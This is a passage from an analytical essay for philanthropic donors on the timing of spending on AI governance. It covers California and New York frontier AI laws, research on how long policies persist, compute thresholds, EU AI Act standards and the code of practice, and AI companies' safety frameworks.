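A donor can't find out from the public record how much was spent on each of these provisions. US lobbying disclosures list the bills discussed and the total spent each quarter, but not the amount spent on each bill. A company's heavy spending against outside audits in one state may therefore appear only as part of its total. On the other side, CSIS mentions that many of the same civil society groups worked on both the European code of practice and the American state bills, in some cases with money from the same philanthropists, but it gives no amounts.

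Newsroom America reports that Elon Musk spent nearly half a billion dollars in the 2026 election cycle and got almost nothing in return.

The same people keep reappearing in the CSIS account, which gives some indication of what early money buys. Wiener wrote both California bills. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the European code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford helped write the report that Newsom commissioned after his veto, and was a vice chair of a European working group. A successor to SB 1047 followed quickly partly because Wiener was still in office and still cared about the issue. If he had retired, California might have waited much longer than a year.

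### Did waiting cost much?

Someone who favors saving could argue that opportunities have steadily improved, and that a donor who has held her money since 2023 has more of them now than she did then. At the end of 2024, no US state had a law of this kind. By December 2025, California and New York had each enacted one, and in 2026 Illinois legislators passed another that restored audits. The main federal proposal went from a ten-year ban on state laws to a bill with licensed auditors and emergency powers. Licensing, which OpenAI supported in 2023 before the idea faded, may return in 2027 if Hashim is right about mandatory approval.

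Someone who favors spending now can point out that organized industry opposition killed SB 1047 and got audits removed from two state laws. That opposition now includes well-funded super PACs, one of which made RAISE's author, Alex Bores, its main target for 2026. CSIS concludes that the strictest approaches won little support and that the more modest ones, which mirror what companies already do, became law. On this view, each year of delay gives the industry more say over what the rules require.

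The facts fit neither version well. Illinois passed in 2026 what California and New York had dropped in 2025, which shouldn't have been possible if opposition simply grew over time. The laws were at their weakest in 2025 and have become somewhat stronger since. Outside events probably explain part of the recovery. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. The Trump administration, which had opposed AI regulation, briefly considered mandatory review of such models before settling on a voluntary scheme in June. Another such event could push lawmakers toward stronger or weaker laws.

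SB 53's weakness is also hard to attribute to delay. Wiener brought a lighter bill because the strict one had failed, and he might have had to do that in any year. The clearer effect of the veto was that California went a year without a frontier AI law while companies released several generations of models. If capabilities are advancing faster in 2027, as METR's measurements suggest, a lost year will matter more.

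The most serious problem with the saver's version is that other people did not save. Advocates were paid to draft, object and negotiate in all of these fights, and their work is much of the reason later opportunities were good. One donor could have held her money from 2023 to 2026 with little effect because others were spending, but that doesn't show what would have happened if they had all waited too. She can decide about 2027 by checking what others are funding. If several well-funded groups are already working on the federal bill's preemption clause, her money may add little there and she can save it. If nobody is paying for the next New York negotiation, or for someone to read the next company draft, that work is probably worth funding at once.

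## How long a policy lasts, and the risk of fixing a bad one

If Congress passes an AI law in 2027, the law might still be in force in 2060, or Congress might repeal it in 2029. If laws rarely last, a donor who misses a vote loses little. If they usually last, and rejected proposals usually stay rejected, one vote can settle a question for decades, and she has a much stronger reason to spend money before it. She needs to estimate persistence, meaning how much passing a policy today, rather than rejecting it, raises the chance that it is in force years later.

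Groups that estimate the value of advocacy have typically assumed that a successful campaign brings a policy forward by about five years, because the policy would have passed eventually without it. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff tested that assumption and thinks five years is too low by a factor of ten or more.

### A century of close votes

Freitas-Groff tracked more than 800 state policies that US voters decided in close referendums since 1900, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023). He looked only at votes within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold, which is usually 50%, because popular policies are more likely both to pass and to survive, and this would distort a comparison of all policies. A measure that got 50.4% probably had about as much support as one that got 49.6%, and bad weather could have swapped the results. If the two groups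 were otherwise alike, any later difference in which policies are in force must be due to the vote itself. Economists call this method a regression discontinuity design.

Passing a referendum raised the chance that the policy was in force 20, 40 or 100 years later by more than 40 percentage points. After a century, just under 80% of the policies that had narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that had narrowly failed. Many of the failed policies were passed within the first few years or decades, and after that the gap closed very slowly.

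Freitas-Groff found no difference in persistence between important and unimportant policies, whether he judged importance himself or used official forecasts of what each measure would cost. This suggests that the result isn't driven by trivial laws that nobody bothers to repeal. The results were also similar across topics and political leanings, and smaller samples of congressional bills and foreign referendums showed a similar pattern.

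The 40-point figure already allows for supporters of a losing measure trying again. If nobody else would ever repeat the campaign, a donor who funds a successful one may have a larger effect, which Freitas-Groff estimates at about 60 points. That estimate relies on the strong assumption that passing a measure has the same lasting effect on the first attempt as on any later one. His simulations show about a quarter less persistence at 100 years for measures with more than 55% support, because popular ideas tend to pass eventually. A donor therefore gets the most lasting effect from a winnable measure that few other people would bring back.

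### Why old laws survive

Freitas-Groff attributes this persistence to fading attention. People put a measure on the ballot when interest in it is unusually high. Interest then returns to normal, and few people care enough to repeal the measure if it passed or revive it if it failed. He found no evidence that voters change their minds after a policy passes, or that passing a policy builds support for it.

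*Policy Persistence* (Coate and Morris, 1995) argues that people who benefit from a policy make choices that give them more reason to pay to keep it. For example, a law requiring outside audits of AI models would lead people to start auditing firms, which would then lobby against repeal. Freitas-Groff's results count against this as the general explanation for why policies last, but an average over 800 policies could hide a few cases where it matters.

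Repeals by Congress fit the attention explanation fairly well. *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization* counts 89 major repeals between 1877 and 2012, or about two every three years. They include the repeal of the Chinese Exclusion Acts in the 1940s and of several New Deal laws after Republicans won Congress in 1994. LSE's *Understanding when and why Congress repeals laws* describes such cases as some of the most contentious and long-running disputes in national policy. But researchers who look for major repeals will find contentious ones, and attention doesn't guarantee repeal. The House and Senate held more than fifty votes on repealing the Affordable Care Act between 2013 and 2016, and the law survived.

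Freitas-Groff found two exceptions that matter for AI. Policies persisted somewhat less if they had received a lot of news coverage beforehand or directly affected many people. Where politicians could bargain over amounts, as with taxes and many bills in Congress, a failed proposal often passed later in a weaker form.

### What the losing side does next

Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023), in *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, compared US towns that narrowly passed a referendum on preserving open land with towns that narrowly rejected one. Their data covered 1,640 referendums that 1,031 municipalities held between 1988 and 2012. Over the five years after the vote, the losing towns held an average of 0.47 more referendums than the winning towns and passed 0.28 more. About 0.3 of the extra 0.47 came in the first year.

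Gill and colleagues conclude that towns often reverse an early referendum defeat. But the winning towns began one approved measure ahead of the losing towns, and after five years they still led by 0.72 measures. On average, conservation funding in the losing towns never caught up. The data also don't show whether a second referendum concerned the same land, so some of the reversals may be new projects.

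In towns where the proposal lost by less than ten points, its margin improved by about 11 points at the next vote. Voters may have become more supportive, or the first result may have been unusually bad. Either way, a close loss doesn't necessarily end the opportunity. A donor who keeps some money back can fund another attempt within a year, while the supporters are still organized.

Elections have lasting effects too. *Long-Term Consequences of Election Results* (2015) applies the same method to US House races from 1946 to 2010. A party that narrowly won a seat was 49 percentage points more likely to win it at the next election than if it had narrowly lost. The effect fell to 34 points at the second election, 24 at the third and 9 at the fifth.

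Individual incumbents seem to explain most of this. The effect fades faster in state legislatures with term limits, and lasts longer when the original race had no incumbent and the winner was probably younger. Members also don't adjust to their districts. A narrowly elected Republican votes conservatively about 39 percentage points more often than a narrowly elected Democrat, and LSE's *Elections have big consequences that last for decades* reports that members keep voting as they did at the start of their careers.

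A seat is therefore less persistent than a typical state policy, but its holder votes on every AI bill in the meantime. However, the study measures conservative and liberal voting, and views on AI don't divide neatly by party, so a donor would need to know a candidate's own record on AI.

### Whether AI laws will last as long

If old laws survive because people stop thinking about them, AI laws will probably be less durable than most. Attention to AI is still rising, and each new generation of models gives legislators a reason to reopen the subject. The initial outcome is then less likely to last, because opponents will have more chances to repeal an AI law that passes and supporters will have more chances to revive one that fails, as when SB 1047 returned within a year as SB 53.

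But attention to AI as a whole may not extend to every clause. Legislators could argue for years about whether to license the most powerful models and never revisit who counts as a whistleblower. A donor who gets an obscure clause right in the first law might see it last for decades.

AI laws are also unusually easy to bargain over. Unlike a referendum, which voters can only accept or reject, an AI bill contains reporting deadlines, fines, start dates and size limits that negotiators can adjust one at a time. The European Union, for example, postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems before they had taken effect. Because a law can remain in force but lose most of its strength, the donor should estimate how long the provisions she cares about will last, rather than how long the law will.

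Freitas-Groff suspects that many policies will stop mattering because circumstances change before anyone repeals them. For most of the policies he studied, that could take generations. But an AI rule might become pointless within a few years, either because companies build systems in a new way or because AI has changed the world so much that the rule no longer applies.

### Fifty years of a rule, or five

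Suppose a rule on reporting AI accidents would stay in force for 50 years and do the same amount of good each year. If AI changes the world so much after five years that the rule becomes irrelevant, only the first five years count. A donor comparing the rule with other uses of her money should then value it at a tenth of what it would be worth over the full 50 years.

That isn't in itself a reason to save, because a rule passed later would become irrelevant at the same time. Delay loses a larger share of a rule's value when the horizon is short. A two-year delay loses 4% of the value if the rule would have mattered for 50 years, but 40% if it would have mattered for only five.

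If nothing else changes, *q* in the break-even rule is therefore 0.96 in the first case and 0.6 in the second. If rivals' money keeps pace with the donor's, as before, *G* is 1.98*q*, or about 1.9 and 1.2. She should save in both cases, though the second is close. With a three-year delay, *q* drops to 0.4 in the five-year case and *G* drops to about 0.8, so she should spend now.

The assumption that a policy is equally valuable every year may be wrong. If most of the benefit comes in the fifth year, when AI systems are most dangerous, a two-year delay loses little of it as long as companies are complying by then. Some rules could also matter beyond the five years. A law that decides who controls the government's AI systems might shape what comes afterwards, so the donor shouldn't cut its value by 90%.

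Elections lose much less than laws do under a five-year limit, because their effects come sooner. The House figures imply that a narrow win gives a party 4.5 to 4.8 extra years in the seat over the next twelve, if the effect at the fourth election falls between those at the third and fifth. About 3.3 of those years fall within the first five, so the donor would keep roughly 70% of what she paid for, compared with 10% for the 50-year rule.

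### Early rules and what their authors can't know

Bad laws can persist just as good ones do. Stanford IRiSS, a social science institute that supported Freitas-Groff's research, says his results imply that many policies are out of line with social welfare. Similarly, Coate and Morris show in theory that politics can lead to a series of policies that leaves some people worse off, and nobody better off, than another available series would. A donor who helps pass a bad AI law may find it as hard to remove as a good one. By the same logic, helping defeat a bad bill can have effects as lasting as helping pass a good one.

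The danger is greatest for early rules because of the Collingridge dilemma, which the British scholar David Collingridge described in 1980. Governments can easily change the course of a new technology, but nobody yet knows enough about its effects to say which changes are needed. By the time the effects are clear, companies and customers depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. People who want donors to save tend to emphasize how little is known early on, while those who want them to spend now tend to emphasize how hard the technology is to change later.

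Computing thresholds are a good test case because legislators wrote specific numbers into law, and there is already evidence of how those numbers have aged. A threshold decides which developers a law covers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines it as a simple rule that compares a quantity with a fixed value and applies more scrutiny above it. Most AI thresholds count the arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, as SB 53 later did, and the EU's AI Act has one at 10²⁵. SB 1047 also set a threshold of $100 million in training costs.

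Counting FLOP made sense for several reasons. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues that training compute is objective and lets regulators act early. A developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody can yet test what the model can do. The threshold also exempts universities and small companies without case-by-case judgments.

The weakness is that developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. Estimates collected in *The Closing Window* (2026) range from a threefold to a sixtyfold reduction per year. A model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today would need only 10²⁵ in about 25 months at the slow rate, or in about seven months at the fast rate.

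This seems to have happened to SB 53 within 14 months of its signing. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He said that relying on this threshold alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, outside the rules. Anthropic called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June it has proposed 10²⁵.

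David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, had made the opposite complaint four days earlier. In EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he warns that a 10²⁵ line would burden smaller developers and so help richer ones. The article puts the proposed line at about a hundredth of the roughly 10²⁷ FLOP associated with leading models. The 10²⁷ figure doesn't fit McCandlish's account of Claude, although other companies may use far more compute than Anthropic. Outsiders can't easily check, because the big AI companies usually keep these numbers secret. McCandlish expects the lower line to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, which makes his proposal look less self-serving, but that expectation too rests on his belief that Anthropic trains more efficiently than they do.

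The two men also seem to want the threshold for different purposes. A threshold meant to cover every model above a certain level of danger has to fall as training becomes more efficient, while one meant to cover only the few leading developers may have to rise as they spend more. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that a definition drawn too broadly puts unnecessary rules on relatively harmless models. Legislators who write only a number into a law leave this disagreement unresolved.

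Even a well-chosen threshold would miss some powerful models. A developer can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing ones, or run a finished model with more computing power for each answer. The last method needs no extra training, and *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that no existing threshold regime imposes any duty for using it.

Legislators could have foreseen some of this. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Sara Hooker, who called hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk." *Toward a Global Regime* predicted in June 2025, three months before Governor Newsom signed SB 53, that progress would soon make any fixed threshold outdated. Critics could see that the threshold would become outdated, but not how fast or which models it would miss. A donor could have funded more research before the vote, which might have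 produced a better way to change the threshold but probably not the right number.

### Keeping a rule adjustable

An expiry date is the bluntest way to limit a mistake. The law ends unless the legislature renews it, rather than staying in force until repealed. This removes bad laws, but good ones can lapse too. Suppose a donor thinks a law is three times as likely to do good as to do equal harm, and that without an expiry date nobody would repeal it. The expiry date then helps only if legislators are more than three times as likely to let the law lapse when it is harmful as when it is useful. For example, if they would let a harmful law lapse 60% of the time, the expiry date helps only if they would let a useful one lapse less than 20% of the time.

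Legislators are more likely to manage that if people are still paying attention when the law comes up for renewal. If attention has faded, as it usually does, the companies that have to obey the rule may be the only ones who take part. A donor who accepts an expiry date should therefore set aside money for the renewal. An expiry date around 2030 is risky, though, because the law might lapse just as AI systems become powerful enough for it to matter most.

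A scheduled review is gentler, because the law stays in force while officials report regularly on whether it still makes sense. As signed, SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend any updates to the law's main definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027. The first report will be due within weeks of McCandlish's statement. Legislators can ignore a review, however, and then the old number stays. A donor can cheaply make an update more likely by paying someone to send the department evidence and find a legislator willing to sponsor the change.

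Delegation makes a policy faster to update, but legislators give up some control. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission update the computing threshold without full approval by the European Parliament, as *Toward a Global Regime* explains, although that doesn't settle how experts should choose the new number. An official who can lower the threshold when models become more efficient can also raise it when industry complains, and companies can afford to lobby an agency for years after the public has stopped watching. The clause on smaller developers that legislators cut from SB 53 would have been a limited form of delegation.

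Flexible rules can also disappear quickly. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, after 15 months, while California law still has a threshold with the same number. Foster argues in *Persistent unilateral action* that such orders may be short-lived for reasons beyond their weaker legal status. Presidents tend to act alone when the groups that want a policy are weak, and those groups can't protect it later. An executive action that strengthens its supporters can survive a hostile successor. On this view, delegating a threshold to an agency is safer if someone outside government can defend it.

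Legislators might avoid discretion by writing a formula into the law, such as a line that falls tenfold every year. That locks in a guess about the speed of progress instead of its level. After three years, the line would be 37 times too low if the threefold estimate is right and 216 times too high if the sixtyfold one is.

McCandlish suggests also considering what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research. Capability tests don't become outdated in the same way, but *Toward a Global Regime* rejects them as the main threshold because no set of tests can cover every risk. A law could combine the two by using a low computing threshold to decide which models a company must test, and the test results to decide which heavier duties apply. But *The Closing Window* warns that governing AI through computing power would probably become infeasible if someone could train a catastrophically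 dangerous model on a single consumer chip.

For a donor deciding what to fund in 2027, these differences matter more than whether early rules are good or bad in general. A burdensome requirement tied to a fixed number may be wrong within a year or two, so she has reason to wait for better evidence or insist on a way to revise it. Whistleblower protection depends much less on how companies train their models. Disclosure rules also produce evidence that later rules need, but only from the developers they cover. She could sensibly use early money to argue for a lower threshold for reporting than for more expensive requirements, so that regulators learn about dangerous models below the main threshold.

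## Technical standards and the European rules that depend on them

The EU's AI Act requires companies that sell high-risk AI systems, such as software for screening job applicants, to run a quality management system, but it sets out only in general terms what that system has to cover. A committee of outside experts worked out the details in EN 18286, a standard for CEN and CENELEC, two private organizations that publish European standards. A donor who followed only the votes on the AI Act would have missed the stage when those experts decided what a company has to do in practice.

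### How a standard is made

A standard starts as a proposal, often from a national standards body such as Germany's DIN or Britain's BSI. If enough members agree, a working group of technical experts writes and revises drafts until nobody maintains a serious objection. The national bodies then collect comments on the draft and vote on it. At the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), that stage lasts 12 weeks, and a whole project typically takes about three years. Members review each published standard at least every five years and decide whether to keep, revise or withdraw it.

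When a European law depends on a standard, the European Commission requests the standard, then checks the finished text against the law. If the text fits, the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The text is then a harmonised standard, and a company that follows it is presumed to meet the matching legal requirements.

Anyone with a stake in a product can in principle help write its standards, but most participants come from firms that make the product or buy it as a component, and non-commercial groups are under-represented, according to *Standards for global markets* (Büthe and Mattli, 2010). A national body such as DIN or BSI usually appoints the experts and casts the vote. A charity that wants its expert to take part has to persuade such a body to appoint her, and then pay for years of meetings.

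### What early participants gain

Later texts tend to build on earlier ones, and this is now official EU policy for some technical standards. Some products, such as medical devices containing AI, fall under both the AI Act and older safety laws. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) states that new standards for these products should be based on the harmonised standards already cited for each law. A weak definition in the first AI standards could therefore reappear in many later ones.

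Companies also design products and paperwork around a standard, which gives them a reason to resist changes. American letter paper and the A4 sheet used elsewhere differ only slightly, yet both have remained in use for decades despite the inconvenience. Governments make standards even harder to change by citing them in law. Members of the World Trade Organization must use international standards whenever possible as the basis for technical rules that affect market access.

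The best evidence on who wins in this process comes from surveys by the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli. In 2001 and 2002 they asked standards managers and technical experts at manufacturing firms in five countries about international standard-setting. About 95% of the European respondents and 87% of the Americans expected standards to become increasingly international. The vast majority of the Europeans welcomed this, but the Americans were almost evenly split.

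In *The New Global Rulers*, Büthe and Mattli explain the split by how well each side's domestic institutions fit the international ones. A European country typically has one national body, which gathers firms' views and takes a single position to ISO. American standard-setting is divided among many competing organizations. They conclude that influence depends less on a country's economic power than on whether its standard-setters can "provide timely information and speak with a single voice."

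This research cautiously supports paying for early participation. The surveys covered firms, which have information a committee needs because they know how the products work. A charity could arrive just as early and find less demand for what it knows. The research also compares national institutions and doesn't measure what one more expert achieves. Its point about a single voice is a useful warning to donors, who might otherwise fund several groups to propose different versions of the same clause.

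Publishing a standard first doesn't guarantee that the EU will use it either. ISO and its sister organization, the IEC, published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organization, in 2023. The European Commission considered using it for the AI Act but decided it was unsuitable, according to the Commission's reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission found that the standard and the act had different aims and understood "risk" differently. ISO's management standards treat risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organization's objectives, whereas the act is concerned with harm to people's health, safety and rights. The ISO standard still had some influence, because an annex to CEN's *prEN 18286*, the draft European standard, shows how the two correspond.

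### Five years to one European standard

EN 18286 is the first standard to support the AI Act, and it took a long time to gain legal effect.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| June 2021 | CEN and CENELEC set up a joint AI committee, JTC 21 |
| May 2023 | The Commission requests standards for high-risk AI by April 2025 |
| June 2025 | The Commission extends the missed deadline to August 2025, which the committee also misses |
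| October 2025 | The draft of EN 18286 reaches the public comment stage |
| June 2026 | CEN and CENELEC approve the standard |
| July 2026 | They publish it |
| October 2026 | It gains legal effect as a harmonised standard |

Getting from the Commission's request to legal effect took 41 months. The other standards the Commission requested, on subjects such as risk management and cybersecurity, were still in development in October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service has since updated.

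Adam Leon Smith, who writes about AI standards, gives several reasons for the delay. The timetable was tight from the start, and JTC 21 is one of the largest and most varied European standards committees, which makes consensus slow. The Commission also asked for standards in areas that had no established good practice to write down. Smith adds that harmonised standards have been late before.

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC tried to speed up the development of standards. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a plan for a small group of "already-active experts" to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then make final comments before the public saw the drafts. If the national bodies approved a draft at the public comment stage, there would be no second vote, and the committee would deal with any comments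 in the next version of the standard.

These changes sharply reduced what a newcomer could achieve. A donor who decided in October 2025 to fund an expert could not have placed her in the drafting group, because she wouldn't already have been active. Even an excellent public comment from her might not have affected anything until the standard's next edition. The law firm CMS reported that several committee members warned that the shortcut could undermine consensus.

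### Who took part, and what they changed

The committee, JTC 21, includes people who don't work for AI companies. EU law recognizes four organizations that represent small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and workers in standard-setting, and all four follow the committee's work. The small-business group leads the working group on quality and risk management standards. The consumer group, ANEC, has experts in every working group, while the environmental group mostly observes. Charities such as 5Rights, which campaigns for children's rights online, also take part.

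It is unclear how much room this leaves for industry to dominate. Corporate Europe Observatory, the campaign group whose complaint led to the Ombudsman's inquiry, says a few large companies do dominate. The Commission replied that in a 2025 questionnaire, civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the committee's experts. But the Commission has no official figures, and the committee's membership list doesn't name members' employers. "Independents" may also include consultants with industry clients, and the campaign group wanted consultants to be required to name those clients. On November 27, 2026, the Ombudsman asked the Commission for more transparency (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

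It is even harder to establish what outside experts changed. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* states that ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning and argued for clear requirements on consumer protection and accountability, but it doesn't identify a clause that was added or changed because of ANEC. Outsiders can't find such changes by comparing drafts, because CEN and CENELEC keep working documents confidential.

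A funder can partly get around this problem. The copyright policy generally lets contributors keep using their own material, so an expert may be able to show her funder the wording she proposed. The funder can then compare it with the draft released for public comment. If nothing resembling it appears after two years of meetings, the seat may not be worth renewing.

The costs are easier to find. On average, the EU gives ANEC €1.37 million a year, the environmental group €833,000 and the trade unions €366,000, while the small-business group receives €1.65 million in project grants. The total, about €4.2 million, covers all their work on European standards, not just AI. The Commission considers that these grants offset most of the groups' costs. No comparable figures exist for philanthropic spending on JTC 21, but the money for a modest American advertising campaign could pay for several experts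 for years.

### How late standards helped delay the law

Most of the AI Act's duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in hiring, were due to start on August 2, 2026. Six days before then, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus came into force and postponed them to December 2, 2027. It also delayed the duties for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, by a year to August 2, 2028.

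The Omnibus cites late standards as one reason for the delay. Companies would have had to meet the requirements without the technical solutions the standards were supposed to provide. Many countries had also been slow to set up bodies to check compliance. The European Parliament approved the change by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. According to a summary of its *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026), the delay was meant to ensure that the standards were in place.

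Politicians also had other motives. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) notes that the changes came with promises to simplify rules, reduce burdens and protect Europe's competitiveness. Raposo thinks the act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus only gave Brussels more time. The original date might have slipped even if the standards had been finished, but supporters of the delay would have lost their most practical argument.

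The Commission's original proposal, from November 2025, would have tied the start of the duties to the availability of standards. According to Leaseurope, a leasing trade association, a transition period would have begun once the standards and other specifications were ready, and the duties for stand-alone systems would have started by December 2, 2027 at the latest. A company that wanted to postpone its duties would have gained from slow drafting, and it might have had a seat on the drafting committee. Nobody has shown that any member stalled, and fixed dates remove much of the incentive to stall. But if the remaining standards are still missing in late 2027, industry could ask for another delay on the same grounds. A donor who wants the law to apply on time therefore has reason to pay people to help finish the standards, even if she has no strong view about their content.

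### The code for general-purpose models

Many AI safety donors worry about dangers such as a frontier model helping someone build a biological weapon. The AI Act deals with these through its rules on general-purpose models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT, and high-risk standards have little to do with them. The Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models by October 2026. Companies can instead follow a code of practice, which independent experts drafted in about ten months and published in July 2025, after several rounds of comments from companies, academics and civil society. Following the code helps a company show that it complies with the Act, but doesn't create a legal presumption of compliance, as following a harmonised standard does.

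The code was therefore a much faster way to influence European rules than a standard, and it relied heavily on academics such as Yoshua Bengio. The part on severe risks requires companies to write safety frameworks. Nobody has published a clause-by-clause account of what philanthropically funded groups changed in it, or what their work cost.

People who missed the drafting can still influence how regulators read the code. In October 2026, 15 months after the code came out, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examined one commitment, which covers who at a company is responsible for managing the gravest risks. The code requires companies to assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the system works. The report analyzes the legal text, compares it with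 practice in other safety-critical industries and offers a detailed checklist. A researcher who knew how nuclear plants or banks divide these responsibilities could have contributed to the report without having helped write the code.

Official advisers have some influence too. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that in November the AI Act's Advisory Forum elected someone from the nonprofit Center for Democracy and Technology Europe as co-chair for two years. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who chairs a separate scientific panel, helped build Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which depended on philanthropy in its early years. Donors who supported such centers a decade ago helped train people the EU later appointed, though advisers don't necessarily change decisions.

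### The American and international calendars

American standard-setting is less centralized. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, publishes voluntary guidance such as its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework. It also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, known as the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, which tests AI models under voluntary agreements with companies. In early 2026 the center asked for public comments on securing AI agents and launched an initiative on agent standards. Federal bills would write the center into law, but for now the commerce secretary can change its mission without a vote in Congress.

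Voluntary guidance can acquire legal force. The AI law that Texas enacted in 2025 gives a defense to a company that finds a violation through its own internal review and substantially follows the most recent version of NIST's guidance on generative AI or a similar framework. When NIST revises that guidance, the Texas defense changes without a vote in Texas, so donors who missed the first version have another chance to influence it.

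NIST also began a pilot project in 2025 to write "zero drafts" of standards, which it develops with public input and then offers to private standards bodies as a starting point. Outsiders can comment on a zero draft without a committee seat, which makes this one of the cheapest ways to influence a standard early. Participation becomes slower and more expensive once a private body takes over the text.

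ISO's revisions are easier to plan for. Its five-year rule requires members to review ISO/IEC 42001 by 2028, and a three-year revision after that would appear in 2031. Some new ISO drafts also go through the European process at the same time. Smith mentions one in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, ISO/IEC 24970, which covers how AI systems keep logs. An expert who improves such a draft can affect both the international and European versions.

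### When a missed round is more than a delay

Several chances to correct a European standard remain after it is drafted. The Commission can refuse to cite it. If the Commission does cite it, the European Parliament or a member state can object formally, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. These powers can stop a bad standard but are little use for adding a good clause, so a donor who misses the drafting usually has to wait for the next edition to add one.

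Waiting for the next edition does little harm if the clause concerns something companies can easily change, such as how long they keep test records. It does much more harm if the first edition fixes a basic concept that other standards then adopt, because changing the concept later means reopening all of them. Waiting can also exclude people from later work, as with the fast-track drafting group, where a place depended on having taken part earlier. If AI is changing quickly, even an excellent next edition may come too late to matter.

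Work on standards for general-purpose models hasn't begun. If the Commission requests them in January 2027 and they take as long as EN 18286 did, the draft would go out for public comment in June 2029 and gain legal effect in June 2030. A donor who saved until mid-2029 would start funding the work after the working group had settled the structure and main definitions. If the AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 is right, even experts who joined at the start would be working on rules that took effect about three years too late. In that case, the code of practice is the better target. AI tools might shorten the drafting, but people would still have to agree on the text.

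Suppose an expert costs €150,000 a year, an invented but plausible figure. Funding her for all 41 months would cost about €500,000. Suppose also that commenting in 2029 would achieve only a fifth as much as taking part from the start, so *q*, the leverage of later work relative to today's, is 0.2. With the earlier figures of a tenfold return and AI doing half the work almost for free, a saved euro achieves *G* = 19.8*q*, or about four times as much as one spent now, so the rule appears to favor saving.

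But that assumes the donor can usefully spend all €5 million on the same draft in 2029, and ten times as many comments won't have ten times the effect. If the committee can use only one good set of comments, that set will cost about €250,000 and achieve a fifth of what the early expert would have. The donor would have to spend the remaining €4.75 million on something else. The early expert is worth funding if the other four fifths of her influence matter more than whatever that money could do in 2029, which could easily be true for a donor with billions to spend and a shortage of good projects.

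## Rules that AI companies set for themselves

Company rules are the fastest way to change how frontier models get built. An AI company can adopt a safety rule in an afternoon, while Europe's first AI standard took more than three years to go from request to legal effect. However, a company can drop a rule as quickly as it adopted it.

### From one company's policy to state law

Safety frameworks have the longest record. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorted AI models into levels by how much harm their abilities could do and set security and safety measures for each level. Anthropic promised to pause training if a model was about to reach a level it wasn't ready for. METR, then a small donor-funded project called ARC Evals, had worked out the general idea and advised Anthropic on the policy.

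Rivals soon wrote their own. OpenAI (2023) said in October, shortly before the UK's AI summit, that it was developing a framework, and it adopted its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) in December. Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. That month, the companies that signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments promised to publish frameworks stating what level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. The frameworks were due by the Paris summit in February 2025, and OpenAI (2025) issued a progress report a few days before it.

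In September 2025, two years after Anthropic published its policy, California passed a law requiring the largest developers to publish a framework. New York did the same in December. A small nonprofit's idea had become law in two states, about as good a result as funders of early governance work can hope for.

However, the duty to publish a framework makes it hard for a company to have none, but does much less to preserve any particular promise. In May, OpenAI (2026) responded to the new rules with a separate document for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and kept its Preparedness Framework for its own decisions. The *Frontier Governance Framework* says that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently and doesn't depend on the computing thresholds in the law. OpenAI can therefore loosen the Preparedness Framework without changing the legal document.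 California also lets a company revise its legal framework, as long as it publishes the change and gives a reason.

### Promises with new conditions

Companies had started to change those promises before the state laws passed.

| Company | Original promise | Later condition |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023: pause training if safeguards for the next level aren't ready | February 2026: no longer promises to pause on its own |
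| OpenAI | December 2023: release a model only if its risk, after safeguards, is "medium" or lower | April 2025: release a highly capable model once its risks are "sufficiently minimized"; may adjust requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Google | May 2024: test for dangerous abilities and apply safeguards when a model reaches them | February 2025: adoption may depend on whether other developers adopt similar protocols |

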